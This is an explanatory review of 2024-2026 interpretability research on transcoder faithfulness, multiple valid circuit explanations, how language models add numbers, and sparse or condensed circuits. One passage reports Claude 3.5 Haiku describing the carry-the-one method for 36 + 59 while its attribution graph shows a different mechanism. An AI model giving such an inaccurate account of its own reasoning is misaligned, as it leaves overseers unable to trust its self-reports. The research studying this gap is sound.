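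These results suggest that many of the other features don't correspond to steps in the MLP, but clutter could account for part of the low similarity. The researchers also did not test whether the transcoder predicts the effects of interventions. Transcoders still did better than sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a model whose correct vectors are known. The sparse autoencoder's error was 3.8 times the transcoder's, and the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher for the transcoder.

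### A two-step calculation that becomes a lookup table

Cross-layer transcoders loosen the limit that Olah describes, because a feature in the first layer can supply the output of the tenth without using anything that layers two to nine computed. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study listed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this on a two-layer network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes

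(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer makes the comparisons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both pairs differ, so e and g are 1 and f and h are 0. The sum is 2, and i is 1, which means "true". If b changes to 1, then e drops to 0 and so does i.

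The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but under enough sparsity pressure it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs that make the expression true. The other four activate when one of the comparisons is false and cancel unwanted contributions to the result.

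| | Network on (1, −1, 1, −1) | Cross-layer transcoder on the same input |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Compares a with b and c with d, giving e = g = 1 | One feature recognises the whole input and writes e = g = 1 |
| Second layer | Adds the results and subtracts 1, giving i = 1 | No feature is active; the first-layer feature also writes i = 1 |

A graph made from this transcoder would connect a, b, c and d directly to the final answer. It would contain no arrow from the comparisons to the answer, although the network depends on them.

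We can distinguish the two mechanisms by intervening on the network. Suppose we run it on (1, 1, 1, −1), for which the answer is "false", and set e to 1 after the first layer. Then i becomes 1, because the second layer receives two successful comparisons. A lookup table that reads only the original four inputs would still give 0. The researchers made a related check by cutting the connection between the network's layers, and the network stopped working.

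An ordinary transcoder for each layer, which can't write ahead to later layers, recovered both steps. It also reproduced the outputs perfectly, so the researchers could not have used accuracy to tell which explanation to believe. They acknowledge that a table is unusually easy to learn when there are only 16 inputs. The variety of real text might make such shortcuts impractical and force the transcoder to learn more of the real steps.

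### Why writing to more layers is cheap

The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on a feature's activity multiplied by the length of everything the feature writes, taken as one long vector:

activity × √(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + … + ‖w_N‖²)

Here w₁ is what the feature writes to its own layer, w₂ is what it writes to the next layer, and so on. If the activity and all the lengths are 1, one feature that writes to N layers has a value of √N, while N separate features have a total of N. These values are 1.41 and 2 for two layers, and 3 and 9 for nine layers.

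Some training methods fix the number of active features instead of using a penalty, so a feature counts once no matter how many layers it writes to. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the features with the highest value of the formula above stay active, so writing to more layers can even make a feature more likely to be selected.

The sparser description is legitimate when several layers only strengthen the same feature. In the toy network, however, the second layer computes something new from the comparisons. The penalty doesn't separate these two cases, because it measures only how sparse the description is.

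### Early layers in real models

If the penalty favours shortcuts, cross-layer transcoders should rely heavily on early features in real models too. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer, and trained all the layers of the ordinary version together to keep the comparison fair. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the ordinary version, the numbers were similar in every layer.

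*Cross-Layer TopK* supports this only partly. In Qwen3-8B, the method distributed an average of 10 active features per layer. It assigned 13.8 to the third layer, which is easy to imitate, and only 0.9 to the last layer, whose output earlier features could partly supply. But the allocation peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, where imitation is hardest, so most of the active features did not move to the start of the model.

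The researchers also made attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B and measured how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely next token. The cumulative contribution grew steadily from layer to layer with ordinary transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder.

We would expect skipped steps to produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the model computed many features early and only strengthened them in later layers. The two transcoders also came from different teams, so the difference in architecture may not be the only cause.

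### Two explanations of the MIT licence

The MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies much open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" at the end of this phrase with near certainty. The researchers asked whether the model relies only on memorized text or also on general patterns of English.

In ordinary transcoders, two groups of late features together produce the answer. One promotes "sell" and its other forms, such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit" or "build". On this account, the prediction comes partly from general grammar and partly from a few connections specific to the licence.

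The cross-layer transcoder also had a feature that promotes "sell", but the researchers found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. Most of the connections led straight back to the first two layers, where features either identified particular tokens or were active all the time. Someone with only this graph would conclude that Gemma had memorised the phrase and did not use grammar.

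To test whether the verb features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 other prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active where expected in 11 of the verb prompts and none of the controls. When the researchers pushed the features moderately in the negative direction, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had invented, which Gemma couldn't have memorised.

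This is good evidence that Gemma can use these features to choose the form of a verb, and that the cross-layer graph omits something. It doesn't show how much the features normally contribute to "sell" in the real licence. Gemma might recall the phrase directly, in which case the ordinary transcoders make grammar look more important than it is. The researchers accept this possibility, because nobody knows the correct circuit.

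Olah's example is another reason for caution, because a licence found in many software projects is likely to recur in a transcoder's training data. Either kind of transcoder could therefore have learned a shortcut for it.

If cross-layer transcoders favour shortcuts, the intermediate steps that remain in their graphs are more credible than the direct connections. For example, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Dallas includes a Texas step, even though the transcoder's training favoured skipping it.

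### Whether a different mechanism matters

One reader of the study cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reader asked to see inputs on which the toy network and its transcoder disagree, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the network calculates e = 2 and i = 1, so it outputs "true" even though c and d are equal. Nothing in the original 16 inputs would lead a table learned from them to give the same answer.

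The researchers agreed that the test was worth doing but rejected this as a definition. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the school method. No input will make their outputs differ, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that a behavioural test supports conclusions only about differences that behaviour can reveal.

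The reader's standard is reasonable if the only goal is to predict answers, but it is too weak for changing the model or checking whether it calculates an answer or recalls it. The two multiplication programs respond differently if we alter a partial result, just as the toy network and its lookup table do when we set e to 1.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the whole XOR expression, and asked whether it mattered if the transcoder did so. The researchers replied that it mattered because the transcoder's purpose is to show how this network reaches the answer, and this network takes two steps. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that their argument about the penalty predicts such omissions, but agreed they needed more cases.

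### Possible remedies

The researchers thought the most promising remedy was to measure the length of what a feature writes to each layer and penalize the sum of those lengths. Writing to nine layers would then count as 9 instead of 3. They had not tried this, but another researcher reported trying it while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3. It made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers, and it made the penalty harder to calibrate. The result is informal, but it suggests that the low penalty on extra connections may not be the whole explanation.

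They also proposed letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would need about 400 sets of decoder weights instead of more than 3,000, so training would take much less compute. But a feature could still skip steps within its window, and the transcoder would have to split features that persist in the model for longer than the window.

A third idea is to reward features for following the activity of the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a related experiment on ordinary transcoders, in which each feature began training pointing in the direction of a neuron. This raised the share of features that resembled a neuron in what they respond to after training from 11% to 92%, and training converged faster. The researchers are unsure whether the resulting transcoders describe the computation faithfully.

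They also examined two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In every layer they checked, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This is consistent with the worry about shortcuts, but a real feature that many neurons compute together would also not resemble any one of them.

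## Several explanations for one behaviour: logic networks and addition

The researchers got different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT licence from two kinds of transcoder, and they had no list of all possible explanations to check them against. Such a list is possible for a very small network, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* makes one for networks that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

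### Testing every explanation of a tiny network

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. One was to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, as in the name-completion study. The other was to start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network, as in the Alpaca study.

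For the circuit-first search, the researchers ran every possible circuit as its own network, with all other neurons and connections removed. Of these circuits, 85 always gave the right answer. The researchers then tried to label each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate, consistently with the labels of the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

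A simple case shows how one neuron can have two correct labels. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs:

| a | b | Neuron's activity | Counts as "on" above 0.5 | Counts as "on" above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes |

The neuron is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one. The choice of threshold also affects which labels fit the neurons in the next layer, which multiplies the number of possible explanations.

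The algorithm-first search had the same problem. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a", and the researchers counted 56 such formulas that would fit in a network of this depth. They tested two by hand and found both in the same network, in 159 different placements. Every placement had an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, meaning the network gave the predicted output after every swap. Keeping the map simple therefore does not guarantee a single explanation, since the maps here were only thresholds and intervals, unlike the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied.

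In these totals, the researchers count the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a separate explanation, so someone who only wants to know the algorithm has far fewer to choose from. The circuit-first search also checked only that each circuit is sufficient. A completeness test would presumably reject some of the 85 for leaving out a route that also works. But the search missed some explanations too, because it ignored gates that are spread over several neurons.

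As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. The circuit-first count is a lower bound, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. None of the networks had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because less of the network was spare, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

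The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one working circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209.

Given this result, someone who finds an explanation that passes the tests can't call it "the" explanation without ruling out others. Choosing the smallest doesn't solve this problem, since several may be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. The researchers suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is to predict or control the network. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

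Some of the competing explanations may also be compatible. The neuron in the table carries enough information for both OR and AND because it computes a sum, and each label discards a different part of that sum. Two explanations conflict only if they disagree about something the network does, and they can use different labels or select different parts without disagreeing in this way.

### 75 circuits for copying a sequence

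Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run the same search several times and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, then has to predict the target.

The team varied only how common the words were. They used four frequency bands and a mixture of them, drew three sets of examples for each, and found 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They compared each circuit with 100 random ones that had the same number of edges, and it outperformed all of them. When they removed the circuit from the model, accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six.

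By these tests, all 75 were good circuits, but they were not the same. The researchers measured overlap as

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands overlapped by 0.37 on average, and two circuits for the same band overlapped by only 0.39. Most of the variation therefore came from running the search again on new examples, so the low overlap between bands is not good evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

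To test whether the remaining difference mattered, the team started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others, so edges that looked specific to rare words were almost as useful for common ones. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the shortfall left by the shared edges alone.

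The method can detect a real difference between mechanisms. As a check, the team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue word and to use a memorised table after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

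Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable routes through the same mechanism. This non-uniqueness is milder than in the XOR networks, where the algorithms differed too. But the complete circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. They did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

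### Whole components and single neurons

A circuit for one task should also differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition, name completion and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effect. They defined a task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of its examples.

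They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they removed circuits and compared the damage:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

| Parts | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
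| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The circuits made of whole components are consistent but not very specific to a task, because removing another task's circuit does nearly as much harm as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits are specific, but the examples of a task share few neurons. Li and Subramani also tested circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in one model, and these behaved much like the neuron circuits.

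In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Removing an entire MLP layer is likely to disrupt almost anything the model does. The circuits also depended on the search method. When two methods that estimate the effect of each part were applied to the same task, their component circuits had an overlap of only 0.23. When one of these methods was applied to two different tasks, the average overlap was 0.56.

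### Where the 2026 studies disagree

Rai and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about specificity. Their circuit for addition failed completely on questions about boxes, and their circuit for boxes failed almost completely on addition. Both results can be right, because the tests differ. Rai and colleagues kept a small set of edges and tested whether it was enough for the other task. Li and Subramani removed whole components and tested whether the other task still worked. Two tasks may need the same MLP layer but rely on different connections between it and other parts of the model.

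The same distinction affects how good a circuit looks. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the search selected at least one of them. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, with the largest increase in the largest model.

Researchers also disagree about variation within a task. Rai and colleagues found that for some pairs of task variants, each variant's circuit failed on the other, which they take as evidence of different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues found almost no variation between rare and common words. But the changes the two groups made are hardly comparable. Replacing a common word with a rare one leaves the copying rule unchanged, while asking about the eighth object in a list instead of the first may require the model to find it differently.

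Neither study supports using overlap alone to judge whether two circuits are different mechanisms. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, circuits that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for circuits that worked in both. The copying circuits in the largest Pythia model overlapped less than either group. These values are only roughly comparable because the studies used different models and search methods, but they don't establish a threshold below which two circuits must be different mechanisms.

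Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before searching for circuits. Their program scores every edge for each example and groups examples with similar scores. Given a mixture of name completion and sequence copying in GPT-2, it made seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. It also separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, and in four of these pairs the new circuits clearly worked on different variants. Circuits from random groups did so in two of the seven.

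On pairs with weaker signs of a difference, the program was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also told it how many groups to make when it sorted variants of one task. They treat the groups as untested hypotheses about separate mechanisms.

### Adding with a collection of heuristics

Addition was an exception in Li and Subramani's study. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks. Models therefore seem to have some mechanism for addition, which three teams have described in different ways.

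In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B. They found a circuit for arithmetic with an average faithfulness of 0.96. Most of the calculation happens in the MLP layers in the second half of the model, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to keep faithfulness high.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the logit of 158, along with those of many wrong answers. Other neurons raise the logits of other sets of numbers, and 158 ends up with the highest logit because enough of these sets include it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules apply together, in no particular order.

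For 36 + 59, we can imagine one neuron for results between 90 and 100 and another for results ending in 5. Each leaves several possible answers, but only 95 fits both. Such a system neither memorises each sum nor uses a general method of adding. It could also explain mistakes, since some sums may match too few helpful patterns.

### Adding by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In the residual stream, a number's representation has one part that grows steadily with the number's size and four that repeat, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, so they call the shape a helix.

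Each repeating part works like a dial. On the dial with period 10, every unit is a turn of 36 degrees, and 6, 16 and 26 share one position. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Property of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
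| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 |

The last dial would be enough if the model could read it perfectly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would change the answer. The other dials determine the last digit more reliably, and the steadily growing part distinguishes 95 from 195.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then patched in a representation of the right one. Patching in the model's real activity raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. A version rebuilt from the helix, which has nine components, raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a version rebuilt from the nine directions that capture the most variation in the activity. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix when it adds. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse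 than those nine directions, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about a number.

The evidence for the adding step is weaker. In the proposed algorithm, attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, MLP layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for the answer, and later layers convert this into logits. The researchers found the answer's helix at the last position and took it as compelling evidence that all three models use this algorithm. But a model that looked up the answer in a table could store the result in the same format, so finding the helix doesn't show how the model computed the answer.

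### Two paths to 95

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59, and found two main paths that run in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to a number near 36 and another near 60 activate features for a sum of about 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 activate a feature for this pair, which then activates features for a sum ending in 5.

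Neither path is sufficient. The rough estimate is wrong by 3, and the last digit allows 85, 95, 105 and many others. Together they identify the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5:

| Candidate | Distance from 92 |
|---|---|
| 85 | 7 |
| 95 | 3 |
| 105 | 13 |

In this idealised version, the estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. An estimate of 89 would produce a mistake because it is closer to 85 than to the right answer. The model never has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the rough estimate already includes it.

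### One process in different units

The accounts have a lot in common. The dial with period 10 holds the same information as Anthropic's last-digit path, and the steady part and the dial with period 100 could supply the rough size. The tolerance also matches, since an error of 5 equals 18 degrees on the dial with period 100. A neuron that takes input from the dial with period 10 and activates only near 180 degrees would look like a heuristic for results ending in 5.

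The three teams also studied different units: single neurons, the geometry of the residual stream, and transcoder features. One model could represent numbers as positions on circles, use neurons that each respond to part of a circle, and have features that group this activity by digit or size. Nikankin and colleagues allow for something like this when they describe earlier findings about periodic number features as part of a more complex mechanism.

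The accounts conflict over how the model combines the two numbers. Turning a dial applies one rule to every pair of digits, whereas Anthropic's feature for 6 and 9 resembles an entry in a memorised table. Nikankin and colleagues explicitly deny that the models use a robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark claim to have found one. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

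GPT-J's accuracy doesn't show which explanation is correct. The model got 80.5% of the sums right, and an exact rule would need an added source of error to explain the wrong answers. Either a dial that the model reads imprecisely or a set of heuristics with gaps could produce those errors. Anthropic's feature for 6 and 9 doesn't settle the question either, because transcoders can learn a lookup table even when the original network calculates in steps.

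A better test would be to set the first number's angle halfway between the angles for 6 and 7 and change nothing else. If the model adds angles, the answer's angle should also move by half a digit. If it uses a table, the answer should stay near the entry for 6 or jump to the entry for 7. Until someone runs such a test, the safest description that fits both explanations is that models combine information about the answer's size with information about its last digit.

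### Wrong labels and Haiku's own explanation

Even this description depends on labels that people assign. Nikankin and colleagues used a program to match neurons to heuristics and classified 91% of the most important ones. A neuron qualified if the overlap between the sums that activated it most and the sums the heuristic predicts met a threshold of 0.6. A neuron can therefore qualify even if its label is wrong for a substantial share of those sums. The 91% includes every neuron that sufficiently resembles a pattern on the researchers' list, even if the pattern doesn't describe exactly what the neuron does.

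Feature labels are unusually easy to check for addition, because researchers can plot a feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues still admit that they mislabelled some features in this example. A label can also fit every sum and still be too narrow. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for adding 6 and 9 are also active outside arithmetic problems, for instance in a journal citation where the year can be worked out from the volume number.

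When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph contains no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that nobody described to it. The method Haiku described is a correct way to add 36 and 59, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that Haiku probably used a different one.

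## Models trained to have small circuits

Most models that researchers try to explain were not trained to work in ways people can follow. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was not trained to add in such a way. Researchers usually take a finished model and look for a short explanation of it. They can instead change the model until a short explanation fits. That makes the explanation easier to check, but it may no longer be true of the original model.

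### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every neuron has a connection to every number in the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, describes models trained with nearly all of these connections missing. After each training step, the training method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number of weights it keeps falls over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models.

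The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, a separate program searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Each node in these circuits is a single neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes, and each edge is one nonzero weight.

At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Some of this difference comes from how edges are defined, because almost every weight between two nodes in a dense model counts as an edge.

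### Nine edges for closing a string

One of the circuits ends a piece of quoted text in the code with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
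3. A positive value leads the model to predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The diagram shows every node and edge of the circuit, but it covers only this task. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The team also simplified one step by describing the attention head's query as constant. Fixing the query at a constant value harmed the model's predictions on ordinary code about 18% as much as removing the head's output did.

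The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models make sense individually, far more than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Increasing the total size improves both, but the team had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team writes that having to train a new model is a downside they "put up with" to get clean circuits.

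### Circuits that the sparse model doesn't use

An explanation of a model can be false even if the model is sparse. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced OpenAI's finding about circuit size. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched the models they came from.

One task is to complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". A circuit can do this by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Both rules worked on all the sentences Drori used for the search, because each contained one male and one female name. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times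 from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so they had followed the second rule.

Drori also searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". Other nodes changed roles when the rest of the model was removed. In one circuit, a node distinguishes questions from statements, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a question or a statement.

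A commenter on the post suggests that this happens because a search that can remove thousands of nodes can pick ones whose effects cancel in a way that produces the right answer. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the removed nodes to switch back on, since a faithful circuit should keep working whatever the adversary chooses.

Drori blames the search rather than sparse training, and the results don't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. Drori replaced the discarded activity with zero, which gave smaller circuits, while OpenAI used averages. Drori thinks using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though the circuit for "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. OpenAI's account of quotation marks also has support beyond the circuit's size and loss, because the team patched the nodes to check their descriptions.

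### Eleven neurons for "eat"

*Sparse Transformer* limits a model's activity instead of its weights. Each MLP layer in its five-layer model has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token. This makes the neurons easier to describe. For each sampled neuron, the researchers had another language model write a description and use it to predict which new texts would activate the neuron. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for chance.

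The model learned from short children's stories. It gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The researchers found a circuit of 11 neurons for this prediction. Some respond to words such as "something", others respond to hunger or to named characters, and the later ones make verbs such as "eat" more likely. When the researchers pushed the hunger neuron's activation strongly negative, "eat" became much less likely and verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely.

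The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. Both are simple ratios of probabilities, without the baseline that other studies subtract:

with only the 11 neurons: 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93

with the 11 neurons removed: 0.2 × 0.98 ≈ 0.20

So the model still gives "eat" a probability of about one in five without the neurons that supposedly explain it. Other neurons may promote the same word, in which case the circuit is incomplete. The probability may also come from the attention layers, which the test leaves intact. If attention alone produced the 0.20, subtracting that baseline would bring the completeness score to 0, its ideal value. The published ratio doesn't show which explanation is right.

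The researchers also chose the 11 neurons for this one sentence, so the scores don't show whether the same circuit works for other hungry characters. They repeated the search on 15 more prompts and reached a faithfulness of 0.95 on 14 of them with 50 neurons or fewer (median 12).

### Concentrating one behaviour in an existing model

Training a new model from scratch may be unnecessary. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from an existing model and adds an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The program then repeats four steps:

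1. It ranks the edges by their estimated effect on one behaviour.
2. It cuts the weakest 30%.
3. It trains the adapter so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output probabilities.
4. It keeps the cut if accuracy on the task and general language ability stay within set limits. Otherwise it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar tested this on four behaviours, including name completion, in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of 32 cases, the condensed circuits were smaller than those the best search found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without the adapter, the same program found larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the gain comes from changing the model.

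Small circuits allow tests that are impossible on large ones. A circuit with 13 edges has only 8,192 subsets of edges, few enough to test them all. Senthil Kumar tested every subset for 19 condensed circuits and found that 11 contained no unnecessary edge.

### Comparing the condensed circuit with the starting model

Training the adapter to match the original model's outputs doesn't ensure that it preserves the steps that produce them, so Senthil Kumar compared the condensed circuits with the original models in several ways.

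An ordinary search on the original model returned a larger circuit that typically contained all the edges of the condensed one, while a random set of edges of the same size contained 8% of them. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because condensation uses the same kind of ranking to decide which edges to cut.

The condensed circuits also chose the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples. When both are nearly always right, however, they agree whatever their mechanisms. A finer measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares all the probabilities for the next token:

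divergence = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. The divergence is 0 when p and q are equal for every token. The median was 0.215, the value we would get if the original gave one token a probability of 100% and the circuit gave it 81%.

It's unclear which model this median of 0.215 was measured against. Senthil Kumar presents it as the distance from the original model, but according to the description of the measurements, the main comparison uses the adapted model with all its edges open. If so, 0.215 measures how well the circuit describes the adapted model and isn't direct evidence about the original. A separate comparison with the original GPT-2 on name completion gave a distance of 0.056, against 0.50 for a circuit of similar accuracy found by an ordinary search.

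Predicting the original model's mistakes is a better test of faithfulness, because a circuit can't score well just by agreeing with the model on easy examples. Given one example that the original got right and one that it got wrong, the condensed circuit typically identified the one the original got wrong 89% of the time, compared with 65% for an ordinary circuit with the same number of edges. Only 11 of the 32 cases allowed this comparison, all of them on two of the four behaviours.

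For name completion, Senthil Kumar also compared the result with the mechanism published by Wang and colleagues. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that they named. It keeps all three name movers but drops three of the eight backup heads, perhaps because backup heads do little until the name movers fail.

Senthil Kumar then swapped the value that the S-inhibition heads supposedly carry, which should reverse the answer. The swap reversed it in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The published algorithm therefore describes the condensed circuit better than it describes GPT-2. In GPT-2, routes outside the circuit probably still carry the old value, and condensation cuts these routes.

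Condensing a behaviour can also change how widely the model spreads it. After condensation, an ordinary search found a circuit for name completion that was typically 16 times smaller than before, while the other three behaviours needed as many edges as in the original model. So a small condensed circuit is not evidence that the original model used so few edges.

### Small circuits in unmodified models

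Arora and colleagues question whether researchers need to alter the model at all. They studied Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as whether "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" or "has". Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layers, where many neurons are mixed together. Using the neurons inside the layers made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons using a version of the model with its nonlinear steps held constant, but they tested the circuits in the original model.

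About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on sentences not used in the search. The scores rely on mean ablation and measure only the MLP neurons' contribution, because the attention layers stay intact.

A small number of neurons can still have many connections. When the researchers removed edges as well, they had to keep about 100,000 for a faithfulness above 80%. The quotation mark circuit had only nine edges, though the tasks and models differ.

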